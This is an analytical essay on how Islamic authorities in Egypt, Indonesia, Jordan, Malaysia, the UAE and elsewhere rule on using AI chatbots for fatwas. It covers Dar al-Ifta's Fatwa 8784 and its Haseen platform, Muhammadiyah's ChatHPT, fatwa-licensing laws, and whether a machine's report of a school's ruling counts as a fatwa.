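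Dar al-Ifta was interested in using AI before it ruled on the subject. Its *The Making of the Competent Mufti in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* announces a conference in Cairo on 12 and 13 August 2025. The General Secretariat for Fatwa Authorities Worldwide, an association of 111 fatwa bodies that ‘Ayyad also heads, organised the conference. He wanted it to lay the foundations for training muftis to use AI responsibly. Shortly before the conference opened, Sada Elbalad reported a warning from Ali Fakhr, a fatwa secretary (staff mufti) at Dar al-Ifta. Fakhr accepted that AI could help with some things but said people could not rely on it *completely*, to the point of taking a fatwa from it.

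### Fatwa 8784

Someone wrote to Dar al-Ifta that they often asked several AI applications questions about Islamic law, and asked whether this was allowed. ‘Ayyad answered in Fatwa 8784, dated 22 September 2025. The Arabic original is titled *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, and the English version is titled *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*. The English translates the questioner's phrase about matters "that happen to me" as only "certain issues", so an English reader cannot tell that the person was asking about their own life.

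The argument starts from the premise that AI is permissible in principle. The Quran teaches that God made everything in the heavens and on earth serve humanity, and in a hadith Muhammad says that God pardons whatever He has not mentioned. However, a means takes the ruling of its end, so using AI can be anything from obligatory to forbidden, depending on the purpose. Finding out what God's law requires is a good purpose, so the rest of the argument has to show that AI is a bad means to it.

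Dar al-Ifta first says that a mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim who is honest, upright, vigilant, of sound mind and able to derive rulings. It cites Ibn al-Salah for the rule that nobody may rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even if he is a mujtahid. A chatbot lacks most of them, though Dar al-Ifta never says so explicitly, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. The list is stricter than muftis' practice, because requiring the ability to derive rulings would exclude the transmitters whom Ibn al-Salah himself allowed to do a mufti's work.

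Dar al-Ifta also says experience has shown that AI answers fall short of the precision the field requires, and may be right, wrong or contrary to settled rulings. A fatwa should clear up something unclear, which an unreliable answer cannot do. Dar al-Ifta gives no figures, but the benchmarks support its claim. However, in the passage it quotes on the dignity of muftis, al-Nawawi also warns that a mufti is at risk of making mistakes, so error alone cannot disqualify AI.

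The objection about method is stronger. Dar al-Ifta holds that the applications follow no sound method, cannot identify which sources are authoritative, and cannot assess the information they start from or the conclusions they reach. When a trained mufti makes a mistake, he or a colleague can find it by reviewing his reasoning. There is much less to review when a model generates a ruling from its training alone.

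Finally, rulings based on custom and people's interests change with time, place and person. Dar al-Ifta quotes al-Qarafi's warning against applying such rulings after the custom has changed.

The ruling concludes that relying on AI applications to obtain a fatwa is impermissible. The reason given in the Arabic text is that no program "so far" (*hatta al-an*) matches the flexibility of a human with all the tools of a mufti. This makes the ban sound provisional. If a future model mastered the legal sciences and asked good questions about a person's circumstances, most of the objections would no longer apply, though the model would still not be an accountable Muslim. The conclusion mentions only ability, so the ruling leaves open whether a better machine could ever qualify.

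### Whether the ban covers an accurate report

Suppose the Hanafi who asks about rain gets the answer that his school does not allow combining prayers, with a link to the right page of Ibn Abidin's gloss. Dar al-Ifta defines a fatwa as clarifying a ruling of Islamic law in reply to a question. This definition does not require the mufti to apply the ruling to a particular person's situation, so the answer about rain seems to meet it.

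The question that prompted the fatwa supports the same reading. The questioner was asking AI for "the legal ruling" on things that had happened to them, and did not suggest that the applications posed as muftis or used any particular wording. Someone who asks what the Hanafi school holds, in order to know how to pray tonight, is doing much the same thing. The ban would hardly restrict anybody if a change of wording were enough to avoid it.

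The reasons for the ban fit the example less well. Local custom has no bearing on whether Hanafis may combine prayers in the rain. The link resolves the complaint about sources and lets the reader catch an error. The personal conditions remain, but they are conditions for being a mufti, and Dar al-Ifta does not discuss whether someone who only passes on a mufti's or a school's ruling must meet them too.

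In Fatwa 8784, Dar al-Ifta cites the maxim that a ruling is present when its effective cause is present and absent when that cause is absent. It uses the maxim to explain why AI has no single ruling of its own, but the maxim also helps to decide how far the ban extends. If AI is an impermissible source because its answers have no method or sources and ignore circumstances, the ban does not cover an answer without these faults. But if the cause is that no qualified human is speaking, the ban covers every answer from a machine.

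On the more natural reading, the ban applies when a general chatbot writes its own answer about a school's ruling for someone who plans to act on it, because that person cannot tell whether the answer has any of these faults. It does not clearly apply when a machine finds a passage and the user reads it, since the user then relies on the passage's author.

### The Quran ruling and the "skilled secretary"

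In January 2026 ‘Ayyad answered a similar question about using ChatGPT to interpret the Quran. As Sada Elbalad reports it, he forbade *total* reliance on AI and taking the Quran's meanings from it *independently*, which is a narrower ruling than the headline of MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) suggests. He wanted to protect the text from guesswork and from meanings no specialist had established, and told people to consult recognised commentaries or ask trustworthy scholars.

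Under this rule, a reader could have a model find a passage in a recognised commentary and then read the passage. A Hanafi, for example, could use AI to find passages in Ibn Abidin's gloss, but not to replace the gloss. The operative sentence of Fatwa 8784 has no such qualification, although Ali Fakhr had included one a month earlier.

Dar al-Ifta's staff do not all agree on which uses of AI are acceptable. The news site Masrawy quotes Muhammad Abd al-Samie, another fatwa secretary, as saying that AI tools and websites merely gather what is on the internet, which may be full of errors. He considers it careless about religion to treat them as a source of fatwas or Quranic interpretation. His objection to the sources would be much weaker against a system that used only checked texts. He also insists on a human specialist who collects the scholars' views, studies the texts by al-Azhar's method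 and then rules.

Ahmed Mamdouh, a member of ‘Ayyad's senior advisory committee, went further in February 2026, at a Cairo book fair seminar that Sada Elbalad covered. He called AI a "skilled secretary", useful for organising work but unfit for reasoning, and not to be relied on for *any* information about Islamic law. This rules out reports as well as fatwas, because a report of what the Hanafi school holds is information about Islamic law. Mamdouh did see a need for a corpus of fatwas that AI could draw on, but he thought it would mainly benefit specialists, who know how to use the information and put it in logical order.

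Taher Zaid, who runs Dar al-Ifta's dialogue unit and chaired the seminar, argued that fatwa bodies have to deal with AI rather than simply ignore or reject it, because people will inevitably use it for religious questions. He recalled that the August 2025 conference had included a trial of AI on practical questions about prayer and the hajj, and that Dar al-Ifta had issued a "Cairo Document" on AI and fatwas as a framework for its use. Another speaker said that ‘Ayyad had already begun work on a model for the institution.

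By July 2026 ‘Ayyad had described a test of this system, probably an early version of Haseen, to an audience at the Library of Alexandria. He said that developers had built the system on approved sources, including al-Azhar's reference works and Dar al-Ifta's archive, and that he still supervised it directly. Sada Elbalad reports that when someone submitted a question on which the system had no stored material, it replied "I am not a mufti" and advised finding the competent mufti or institution. ‘Ayyad took this as proof that the system stays within its limits.

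One test is weak evidence, and a developer can easily program a fixed reply for questions that match nothing in a database. The reply is still right, but the system gave it because it lacked relevant material, not because it isn't a mufti. It still isn't a mufti when it has a relevant fatwa stored, yet it presumably answers the user then.

‘Ayyad limited the system's work to sorting information, finding it quickly and helping with the *initial* legal classification of a question. A mufti would then study the facts and give the final ruling. The system would be an assistant for muftis, close to Mamdouh's secretary. But it would do more than look things up, because classification is one of the stages of issuing a fatwa.

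### Haseen

Dar al-Ifta presented Haseen as a result of its September 2026 conference on the family. According to the 23 October announcement in Sada Elbalad's *منصة حصين.. دار الإفتاء تطلق مشروعا عالميا يضم 10 ملايين فتوى*, the official launch was due within two days. On 27 October ‘Ayyad was still going over the preparations with the project's funder, and on 2 November he told the prime minister that the launch was near, according to Sada Elbalad's *تضم أكثر من 10 ملايين فتوى.. المفتي لرئيس الوزراء*. One of his fatwa secretaries has spoken of Haseen as already launched, but Hisham Rabie wrote in a 26 November column for the news site Vetogate that Dar al-Ifta was still preparing to launch it.

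All the available information about Haseen therefore comes from the people building and promoting it. The announcements include no terms of use or accuracy figures. The press coverage is not independent either. The charitable foundation of Mohamed Abou El Enein, a member of parliament, helped pay for the project. He has announced a companion programme, *Ask Haseen*, on the Sada Elbalad television channel, according to the channel's news site, which also published most of the officials' statements.

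#### What it draws on

Haseen is planned as a website and mobile app. Dar al-Ifta says its collection of over 30 million entries includes more than 10 million approved fatwas, along with material on the Quran, hadith, law, legal theory and Arabic. Ten million fatwas in 130 years would be about 210 a day, so many must have been brief replies to individuals. The archive may not record those people's circumstances, in which case a later user could receive an answer that was right only for the person who first asked.

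Officials describe the sources of Haseen's answers differently. Mahmoud al-Tahhan, a fatwa secretary, told a television programme that it answers only from official fatwas signed and sealed by muftis and recorded in Dar al-Ifta's registers. Users can find out who issued each fatwa, and he summed up the platform's aims as responsibility and transparency (reported by Sada Elbalad). The October announcement and ‘Ayyad's descriptions also mention classical works of law and Quranic commentary. Both accounts can be true if the model answers from the fatwas and offers the other works for research. If it also composes answers from legal manuals, the same difficulties arise as with a self-taught reader of law books.

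An answer from Haseen would not normally give the ruling of one particular school. Sada Elbalad reports that in November ‘Ayyad told Bangladeshi students in Cairo that a mufti today should not confine himself to one school. He may need to adopt another school's opinion if it suits the case better and makes things easier for people. Dar al-Ifta's fatwas thus reflect its own choices among the schools. A Maliki who reads one cannot assume that it gives the Maliki ruling, but he knows which institution made the choice and can ask it further questions.

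#### What it offers users

Haseen will have two services, according to Sada Elbalad's report of a telephone interview with the fatwa secretary Mustafa Abd al-Karim. In the first, users put questions to a closed model that Dar al-Ifta supplies with information, and can discuss the answer and ask for clarification. The model answers colloquial Arabic questions in colloquial Arabic. In the second, users send in a question and receive a documented reply from Dar al-Ifta. Another fatwa secretary, Mahmoud Shalabi, told Sada Elbalad that staff can review some questions and that users may be able to obtain a written, approved fatwa, depending on the question.

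This division looks like the classical one between reporting a ruling and giving a fatwa, with the reporting left to the model. Abd al-Karim says the aim is not to devise new fatwas, but he also says the service should give Muslims a clear answer at once instead of making them wait a day or two. He evidently expects people to act on the model's answers, and someone who already has a clear answer has little reason to wait for the documented one.

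‘Ayyad describes the model's task more cautiously. In statements that Sada Elbalad published in November, he said that Haseen is not an independent source of fatwas and that it introduces users to the general principles and rules on a question. It refers complicated personal cases to a specialist mufti, and he said such cases arise in personal status (marriage, divorce and related matters) and inheritance. A mufti has to question the person and consider their psychological, social and economic situation before applying the ruling.

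The husband who lost his temper with his wife should therefore reach a human mufti. So should a son who wants to divide his father's estate. This makes Dar al-Ifta more cautious about inheritance than Al-Zaidi and closer to al-Shehri. Officials have not explained how the model recognises complicated cases on other subjects, such as prayer.

The descriptions also differ on whether users will get fatwas. ‘Ayyad has said the platform will bring "the correct fatwa" to the public, to counter the unregulated ones online (Sada Elbalad). The report of his talk to the Bangladeshi students describes Haseen as relying on AI "in issuing fatwas", though that may be the journalist's wording, since the same report adds that the platform does not replace the scholar who applies rulings to cases. An ordinary user is unlikely to gather from these descriptions that a chat answer is only a report.

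#### Who answers for it

In November ‘Ayyad also gave the closing speech at an online forum that the General Secretariat ran from Cairo for fatwa bodies around the world. He said that AI is an aid that cannot replace qualified human ijtihad, and that scholarly responsibility for a fatwa does not pass to the machine (Sada Elbalad). In another speech there, he said that technology does not release a mufti from his responsibility to examine a question and rule on it (Sada Elbalad). One of the forum's eleven recommendations was to use AI under safeguards that protect the accuracy of fatwas and the privacy of questioners.

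The principle is clear when a mufti uses AI to prepare an answer and then signs it. In Haseen's chat, nobody signs the answer before the user reads it. The mufti who wrote the stored fatwa is responsible for that fatwa, but not for how a model matches it to a stranger's question or for a colloquial paraphrase that drops a condition. If responsibility cannot pass to the machine, it must fall on Dar al-Ifta, which chose the material and offers the service. ‘Ayyad did not say this explicitly, but it is hard to see who else he could mean.

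### Law 86 of 2025

Egyptian law gives Dar al-Ifta a privileged position in this field. President Sisi signed Law 86 of 2025 in June of that year, three months before Fatwa 8784. MENA's *Sisi signs law regulating Islamic fatwas* (2025), from the state news agency, sets out who may issue what:

| Kind of fatwa | Who may issue it |
|---|---|
| General, on public matters | Al-Azhar's Council of Senior Scholars, the Islamic Research Academy and Dar al-Ifta |
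| Private, on an individual's affairs | The same three, al-Azhar's Global Fatwa Center, authorised joint committees and qualified imams of the Ministry of Endowments |

The main dispute in parliament was over the ministry's role in issuing fatwas. Al Manassa's *A quiet showdown over fatwa authority* (2025) reports that Al-Azhar objected to fatwa committees under the ministry and won control of their members' exams and licences, including the power to revoke licences.

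Reports differ on how the law treats religious guidance, such as an imam's advice after prayers. SceneNow's *Council of Ministers Approves Draft Law to Regulate Fatwa Issuance* first describes the government draft's fatwa provisions as applying to religious guidance and scholarly research. It then explains that imams, preachers and other authorised people may give guidance without it counting as a fatwa. The two statements are consistent only if a "not" is missing from the first, and the second is more credible. Parliament later amended the bill, so a summary of the draft is not a reliable guide to the enacted wording.

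The two accounts also disagree about what the penalties are for. Both give a maximum of six months in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 Egyptian pounds, roughly $2,000. In Al Manassa's account, Article 8 imposes them for breaking the rules on publishing or broadcasting fatwas. The Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, a human rights group, says they are for *issuing* fatwas without a licence (EIPR (2025)). The difference matters for an unlicensed preacher who answers a neighbour's question in private, because he has issued a fatwa without publishing it. The minister for parliamentary affairs added to the confusion by assuring journalists that nobody would apply the article to publishing cases.

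None of these accounts contains a provision on AI or software. The law seems to assume that fatwas come from people and committees, who can be examined and lose a licence. The media rule is the most likely to affect developers. According to SceneNow, outlets may carry fatwas only from authorised specialists, and according to EIPR, this duty extends to social platforms. An app that displays a Dar al-Ifta fatwa would presumably comply. If a model composed the ruling, the app would be distributing a ruling that no licensed person had given, but a court would first have to decide that the text was a fatwa and that a private chat was a publication. Calling the answer "guidance" might not help, because the draft reserved guidance for imams, preachers and other authorised people.

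EIPR urged Sisi not to sign the law. It objected that the law hands religious interpretation to official institutions at the expense of independent scholars, minorities and reformers, and that prison sentences for publishing offences violate Article 71 of the constitution. It also expected official fatwas to hold back social change, for example on gender equality and female genital mutilation, and to conflict with state policy, as earlier rulings on bank interest had done. EIPR reads the law as making public fatwas binding. That would break sharply with the traditional view that a mufti's opinion binds nobody, which Ahmed Mamdouh repeated at the book fair.

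EIPR wrote before Haseen, but its objection is relevant to the platform. A chatbot that answers only from Dar al-Ifta's archive is likely to be more accurate about official fatwas than a general model. It will also give every user the views of one state institution, in nine languages at first and, if ‘Ayyad's plans succeed, in thirty by 2030.

### Are the ban and the platform consistent?

Dar al-Ifta could answer that the AI it built is a different kind from the one it banned. The table shows how its reasons for the ban apply to a general chatbot and to Haseen as officials describe it.

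| Reason in Fatwa 8784 | General chatbot | Haseen |
|---|---|---|
| A mufti must meet personal conditions | No mufti stands behind the answer | Muftis signed the stored fatwas, but not the model's wording |
| Answers may be wrong | Even leading models make many errors | Unknown |
| No method or authoritative sources | Mixed material of uncertain origin | Official fatwas and recognised works |
| Rulings change with circumstances | The model often answers anyway | General rules only, with personal cases going to a mufti |

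An approved corpus and human supervision account for much of the difference between the platform and the AI fatwas that Dar al-Ifta ruled against. They almost completely answer the complaint about sources and partly answer the one about circumstances. Whether they also make the answers accurate has to be tested, since a model with a good archive can still pick the wrong fatwa or summarise it badly.

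The corpus cannot supply the personal conditions, however, so ‘Ayyad uses a different defence for these, saying that Haseen does not replace the mufti because a fatwa is more than an answer to a question or a statement of an abstract ruling. But in September 2025 his own institution had defined a fatwa as the clarification of a ruling in response to a question. By that definition, Haseen's chat answers are fatwas, or would be if a qualified person gave them. They fail to qualify only under the narrower account of November 2026, in which a mufti must also apply the ruling to the questioner's situation.

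Commercial chatbots could use this defence too. If stating a general rule and leaving its application to a mufti is not giving a fatwa, then a chatbot that accurately reports the Hanafi rule on rain is not giving one either. Dar al-Ifta could still object that such a chatbot is less reliable and unsupervised, but not that it is acting as a mufti. The ban would then be only a warning about quality, which a company could address by licensing a good collection of fatwas and hiring scholars to check the output.

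A better way to reconcile the two is to treat Dar al-Ifta as the mufti and Haseen as the means of delivery. A user who follows a signed fatwa found through the platform relies on the person who signed it, much as a Twelver relies on his marja' when he reads the marja's manual. He does not rely on AI to obtain a fatwa in the sense that Fatwa 8784 forbids. This fits al-Tahhan's emphasis on signatures and registers and ‘Ayyad's view that responsibility stays with humans. But it would mean giving up the claim that the model merely informs people, because an institution that delivers its fatwas to questioners is guiding them.

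For this to work, users have to receive the fatwa itself. A model that rewords it in Egyptian dialect and then debates it with them adds sentences that no mufti has approved. The chat could show the original text above the paraphrase, with its number, its date, the mufti's name and the facts of the case. Users could then see whose ruling they were following and whether their own case was different. If no stored fatwa closely matched the user's case, the reply from the July test would be correct.

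## Muftis and fatwa bodies outside Egypt

Two years before Dar al-Ifta's ruling, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, Nahdlatul Ulama (NU), forbade Muslims to act on AI's religious answers and urged its own members to build a better AI. Elsewhere, scholars and religious bodies have often accepted AI as an aid for muftis but not as a mufti. A few institutions have themselves offered the public automated answers. These scholars and organisations seldom discuss answers that only report a school's ruling, so one has to infer their view from the reasons they give for their rules.

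### Asking AI without acting on the answer

Scholars from Nahdlatul Ulama (NU) discussed the question at a national conference in Jakarta. Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, who chaired the responsible commission, announced the result at a press conference covered by Antara, Indonesia's state news agency. He said that Muslims may ask AI about religion, but that using its answers as a guide for practice is haram. They cannot yet ask AI for a fatwa, he said, because nobody can guarantee that its answers are true, even if its intelligence may one day exceed that of humans. Antara's *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis* gives the same account and dates the conference to 18–20 September 2023.

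Okezone's later article *Hukum Tanya Agama ke AI, Ini Keputusan dan Penjelasan Munas NU* (2026), which retells one from NU's news site, reports that the conference forbade even asking AI about religion. The stated reason is that a probabilistic system may answer the same question differently each time, so its answers offer no firm guidance. Hidayatullah's version is probably closer to the decision, since he led the commission and spoke during the conference. NU's own website also reported at the time that asking was allowed.

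In Hidayatullah's version, a follower may ask a chatbot about a ruling but may not act on its answer, however the answer is worded. For example, an NU member who follows the Shafi'i school, as most do, might ask whether his school lets him combine the sunset and night prayers while rain is falling. Even if the chatbot correctly reports that it does, he may not combine his prayers on the basis of that reply, whether it began with "you may" or "the Shafi'i school holds". This rule is easier to apply than one about wording because the follower only has to know what he is about to do.

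The ban seems to be directed at the AI now available rather than at machines in general. Hidayatullah complained that non-Muslims still produce most AI and that this biases the answers. He wanted NU to develop a system where members could find religious references, with content from people who have the authority to give fatwas. According to Okezone, helping to improve such systems may even be a collective duty, which binds the whole community until enough members have fulfilled it. It would be strange to require people to build something nobody could ever act on, so NU's scholars presumably expect that followers will one day be able to rely on a good enough system, although Hidayatullah did not promise this.

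Royhan and Haqiqi (2025), two Indonesian scholars in Kediri, East Java, address AI reports of rulings more directly in *Penggunaan ChatGPT Terhadap Fatwa dan Penerapannya Dalam Hukum Syariat*. They class ChatGPT as an inanimate object, which cannot bear legal duties. They add that it is anonymous, and nobody may follow an anonymous mufti's opinions. But they compare using it to reading a classical law book, so they allow a Muslim to accept its information after strict verification. They also grant that it can give a fuller answer than a mufti on a topic such as irregular bleeding, which affects when a woman prays.

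The objection about anonymity applies particularly to answers that report a school's ruling. An answer that begins "The Shafi'i school holds" names the jurists who hold the ruling, but not whoever vouches that they hold it. A follower who can look up al-Nawawi's reputation still cannot look up the reputation of the process that attributed a sentence to al-Nawawi's school, so he needs the verification that Royhan and Haqiqi ask for.

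#### Indonesia's religious affairs ministry

Indonesia's Ministry of Religious Affairs took a similar position in the summer of 2026. Its director of Islamic information, Muchlis M. Hanafi, told a newspaper that young people like AI because it is fast and always available. Republika's *Kemenag* (2026) reports the ministry's view that AI can be an aid but not a substitute for scholars or a main reference on religion. A week earlier, Republika had published the ministry's objections under a headline saying that AI has no teacher, no chain of transmission and no moral responsibility.

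*Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli, 2026), a reader's blog post, also reports Hanafi as saying that religious knowledge involves context, method and wisdom as well as texts, and that people must go to scholars and authorised institutions with any matter that requires someone to determine a ruling or give a fatwa. This leaves some room for AI to report rulings that a school's jurists settled centuries ago, such as the Shafi'i rule on rain, but not to decide whether a particular outburst ended a marriage. Layli goes further and argues that AI is not trustworthy even as a source of information.

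Ma'ruf Amin, a cleric who was then Indonesia's vice-president, had distinguished reports from fatwas more explicitly in January 2024. VOI's *Vice President* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI is a tool that only provides, communicates or informs, "so it cannot make a fatwa". This argument is weak on its own, because by al-Shathri's definition a mufti also informs. Amin's better reason is that a fatwa has to come from a mufti or another authorised person, who works from established foundations. On that view, the model's answer is not a fatwa because the model is not authorised to give one, but a mufti could give a fatwa in the same words.

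#### Türkiye's İttihadul Ulema

The Turkish scholars' union İttihadul Ulema rejects AI as a mufti or religious authority and warns against acting on data that no scholar has reviewed. Yeni Akit reports that the union also objects because a mufti must have sincerity, piety and uprightness, and because the questioner's circumstances, piety and degree of need can all affect the ruling. The union fears that AI will detach rulings from their time and place, and so make lawful things forbidden or forbidden things lawful.

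Yeni Akit ends with a saying, which it attributes to Muhammad, that this knowledge is religion, so believers should look carefully at whom they take it from. The saying is better known as the words of Ibn Sirin, an early scholar whom the hadith collector Muslim quotes in the introduction to his collection. Whoever said it, it means that believers should examine the person as well as the information. The union therefore has little reason to treat a report differently from a fatwa unless a scholar has checked the report, because the follower then has a person to examine.

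### AI as the mufti's assistant

In April 2026, the website of Jordan's Iftaa' Department published an article by Al-Sharif, a researcher. The article is not a ruling by the department. Al-Sharif holds that nobody may attribute a fatwa to AI and that the mufti alone bears religious responsibility for a fatwa. But he considers the use of AI commendable when a mufti directly supervises it. The mufti may use it to collect jurists' opinions, index the evidence, identify exactly where the jurists disagree and search an archive of earlier fatwas. Al-Sharif says that on major new questions the mufti should use AI only to understand the facts. He also says the mufti should tell the questioner that the fatwa is the product of human ijtihad and that AI was only a tool.

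Al-Sharif warns that questioners may confuse a formal fatwa with general education or guidance. He thus accepts that the two differ, but expects people to miss the difference. A chatbot's developer may publish an explanation of Hanafi law for general education, and a reader may still take it as an answer to his own case. Al-Sharif makes muftis responsible for teaching the public to tell the two apart. He offers no evidence on how often people confuse them, but one plausible example is the user who concluded from ChatGPT's reply that he had been wrong about washing off a dog's saliva.

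He also forbids a mufti to relay a ruling without understanding its context and effects. This is stricter than Ibn al-Humam's conditions for a transmitter, which concerned only the source of the report. Al-Sharif is addressing muftis, whom questioners expect to have thought about their case, so his rule has less force for a friend who reads out a passage from a manual. If it applied to every reporter, a machine without understanding would not be allowed to report a ruling, however faithful its wording.

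One of al-Sharif's reasons, that AI cannot distinguish a preponderant opinion from an outweighed one, can be tested. A model might well learn to recognise the set phrases Hanafi authors use to mark the difference. The published benchmarks do not show how often models choose the relied-upon opinion, so his claim is unproven, though it may be right.

Malaysian writers divide the work between AI and scholars in much the same way. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, published by Universiti Malaysia Kelantan, gives the view of Nurul Iman Mohd Zain, a lecturer with a doctorate in Islamic commercial law. She defines a fatwa as the pronouncement of a qualified scholar and permits AI only as a supervised aid in producing one. AI may organise references and compare texts, but scholars must make the decision. *Bolehkah kecerdasan buatan menjadi mufti?* (2026), an unsigned article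 in the newspaper Utusan Malaysia, gives AI a wider role. It says AI may find, arrange and explain religious information, summarise debates and compare views, but may not replace scholars or fatwa institutions.

Neither source has a mufti's authority, and they address different people. Nurul Iman writes about how scholars produce fatwas, so her rule does not settle what a layperson may do with a report he obtains himself. The Utusan Malaysia article addresses the growing number of people who ask ChatGPT about religion. It would let them receive explanations but advises putting scholars first on legal questions. A reader told by ChatGPT that the Shafi'i school allows combining prayers in the rain must still decide whether he has asked a legal question or only looked something up.

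### Institutions that answer the public by machine

Muhammadiyah, Indonesia's second-largest Muslim organisation, has come closest to building an AI that only reports rulings. Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* describes a chatbot that the organisation recently launched after a three-month trial. HPT stands for the collected decisions of Muhammadiyah's council on religious law, which reaches its rulings by collective ijtihad. The chatbot had received about 13,000 questions by the end of the trial and 50,756 by a day after the launch. Questions about prayer and worship were the most common, at about 16% of the total.

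ChatHPT searches 928 pages of decisions and fatwas, 1,222 pages on legal theory, and 2,302 pages about people, institutions and terms. It then writes an answer with references to the original texts, which users can open. It gives Muhammadiyah's position, and includes the Shafi'i or Hanafi view only where it appears in one of Muhammadiyah's own fatwas. Its answers therefore take the form "Muhammadiyah holds that ...", naming an organisation rather than a school.

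Muhammadiyah's chairman, Haedar Nashir, welcomed the service but warned against treating its answers as official fatwas. He said the power to decide and issue fatwas remains with the council and the national conference. He distinguishes a report from a fatwa by institutional procedure, since the council has adopted the fatwa but not the sentences a chatbot later composes.

This may change little for a follower. Smoking, for example, is one of the most popular topics on ChatHPT, and in March 2010 Muhammadiyah issued a fatwa that forbids it and obliges smokers to do all they can to stop. A member who asks about cigarettes should receive a report of that fatwa and a reference to it. The chatbot's report is not itself a fatwa, but the ruling it reports is, so the member has no reason to wait for the council to rule again. Nashir's warning matters more if the chatbot summarises badly. A summary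 that said only "smoking is haram" would leave out the smoker's duty to try to quit.

Berita Harian presents ChatHPT as useful for Muslims who have religious questions but are reluctant to ask scholars. Such people are also unlikely to follow the warning and take the chatbot's answer to a scholar for confirmation. Many users are not registered Muhammadiyah members, and the service is often their first introduction to the organization's approach. A Shafi'i among them could receive an accurate report of a position that his own school does not share.

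The council supplied the documents, and the developers tested the accuracy of the answers during the trial. Berita Harian mentions no scholar who reads the replies before users do. So, as with Haseen, people control the collection and the design, while the machine generates the wording of each answer.

The Indonesian Ulema Council (MUI), a national body of scholars, may follow. *MUI Gandeng UI Kembangkan “MUI GPT”, AI Islam Disiapkan Demi Kemaslahatan Umat* (Setiawan, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Alhadi Bustamam, a professor at the University of Indonesia, proposed a "MUI GPT" to help the council answer the public's questions about its existing fatwas. This too would be a transmitter. Masduki Baidlowi, a council official, gave a motive unrelated to legal theory. He objected that large foreign companies exploit Muslims' data and wanted the council to help shape AI instead of only using it.

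In 2019, well before ChatGPT, Dubai's department for Islamic affairs set up a "Virtual Ifta" service, which Pimentel describes as an experiment with AI-generated fatwas. Pimentel reports that the government ended it within two years, when its attention moved to business uses of AI, so the closure is not evidence that the department had come to regard automated fatwas as illegitimate. *Ifta* means the giving of fatwas, so the name didn't present the answers as mere reports.

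During Ramadan in 2025, Saudi authorities introduced the Manara robot at the Grand Mosque in Mecca. It answers religious questions in several languages and connects visitors with senior clerics by live video when a question is complex, according to *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta Bans Use of AI Tools Like ChatGPT*, an article on the news site iAfrica. The video link removes much of what makes referral ineffective elsewhere, because a visitor does not have to find a mufti, make an appointment or explain himself to an imam he knows, and the cleric can ask him questions at once.

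The weak point is how the robot identifies complex questions. A pilgrim who asks whether he may combine two prayers might not mention that he is a Hanafi, or that he is about to leave for Arafat. Because the question sounds simple, the robot might answer it without calling a cleric to the screen, and he would then have no chance to correct a mistake.

### How Emirati law defines a fatwa

Since Dubai's experiment, the United Arab Emirates has put fatwas under a federal law that does not mention AI. *Federal Law No. (3) of 2024 Regarding the UAE Council for Fatwa* (2024) defines a fatwa as "the expression of a Shari'ah opinion on any matter of public or private concern". Private fatwas concern individuals' worship and transactions. Only the Council for Fatwa may issue public fatwas, which concern contemporary issues that affect the country's stability or could divide society.

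The definition does not require a qualified jurist, a questioner or application to a particular case. Legislators had reason to leave out the qualification, because they wanted to fine people who give fatwas without a licence and could not do so if an unlicensed person's answer did not count as a fatwa. In classical theory, a developer can argue that a chatbot's answer is not a fatwa because no mufti gave it, but under this law the lack of a mufti could expose the developer to a penalty.

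Whether the definition covers a report depends on the word "expression". A model that writes "you may combine the prayers" expresses an opinion about Islamic law, while one that writes "the Shafi'i school allows it" arguably describes an opinion that others have expressed. However, the law also penalises anyone who *publishes* a fatwa outside the permitted circumstances, and a person can publish someone else's opinion. A developer might therefore face more legal risk if its chatbot displayed a mufti's fatwa than if it summarised a medieval manual, even though the fatwa would be the safer guide for users.

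Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 dirhams, about $2,700 to $54,000, and double for a repeated offence. They apply to anyone who gives private fatwas to the public without a licence or permit, and to media institutions, websites and social media users who set up a fatwa website without one. A court may also block the site for up to a year. The law covers companies as well as individuals, so a prosecutor would not have to treat the model as a person. But prosecution requires a written request from the council's chairman, who could decide not to make one against general chatbots.

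The law also bars fatwas on matters that existing legislation regulates. Divorce probably falls under this ban, because the UAE has a personal status law. A licensed mufti might then have to decline to answer the husband who lost his temper, and a chatbot that told him "according to the Hanafi school, you are divorced" would be giving an opinion that a licensed mufti could not give.

The council is responsible for answering the public's questions and developing digital services to do so. An automated answer from the council would therefore come from a body with legal authority over fatwas. The law requires everyone in the country to follow the council's public fatwas and forbids them to dispute these in public, which makes such fatwas more like regulations than like the advisory opinions al-Qarafi described. The law does not make private fatwas binding, so the answer to a worshipper's question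 about rain is still advisory.

### What the International Islamic Fiqh Academy decided

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, brings together jurists from many countries, and its resolutions carry weight among Sunni scholars. It considered AI at a session in Doha on 4–8 May 2025. In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the development and use of AI are permissible by default under six conditions:

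- Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful.
- It brings benefit and prevents harm.
- It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It protects information and preserves private and public rights and freedoms.
- It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
- Its use is honest, properly documented and transparent.

The resolution does not mention fatwas, muftis or people who ask religious questions, so it does not establish a rule that scholars must vet AI's answers. Nor does it license AI fatwas, because a default permission to use a technology does not make the technology a qualified mufti. Dar al-Ifta also began from the permissibility of AI and still ruled against relying on it for fatwas.

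Two of the conditions are somewhat relevant to reported rulings. An answer with an invented quotation from *al-Mughni* would breach the requirement of honesty and documentation, while one that linked to the real passage would largely meet it. The condition about preventing harm could count against a model that tells people whether they are divorced. But both conditions apply equally to a medical chatbot, and neither depends on whether a religious answer is a report or a fatwa.

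The academy also recommended studying whether the law should grant AI legal personality. A model with that status might be able to owe damages, but it would still not be answerable to God, which is what jurists mean when they say a mufti bears responsibility for his fatwa.

### Which objections a perfectly accurate report would still face

A model that always gave a school's relied-upon opinion, with all its conditions and a genuine source, would meet some but not all of the objections that these bodies and scholars raise.

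| Objection | Who raises it | Does a perfectly accurate report still face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers may be wrong or inconsistent | NU | No, if followers can know that it is accurate |
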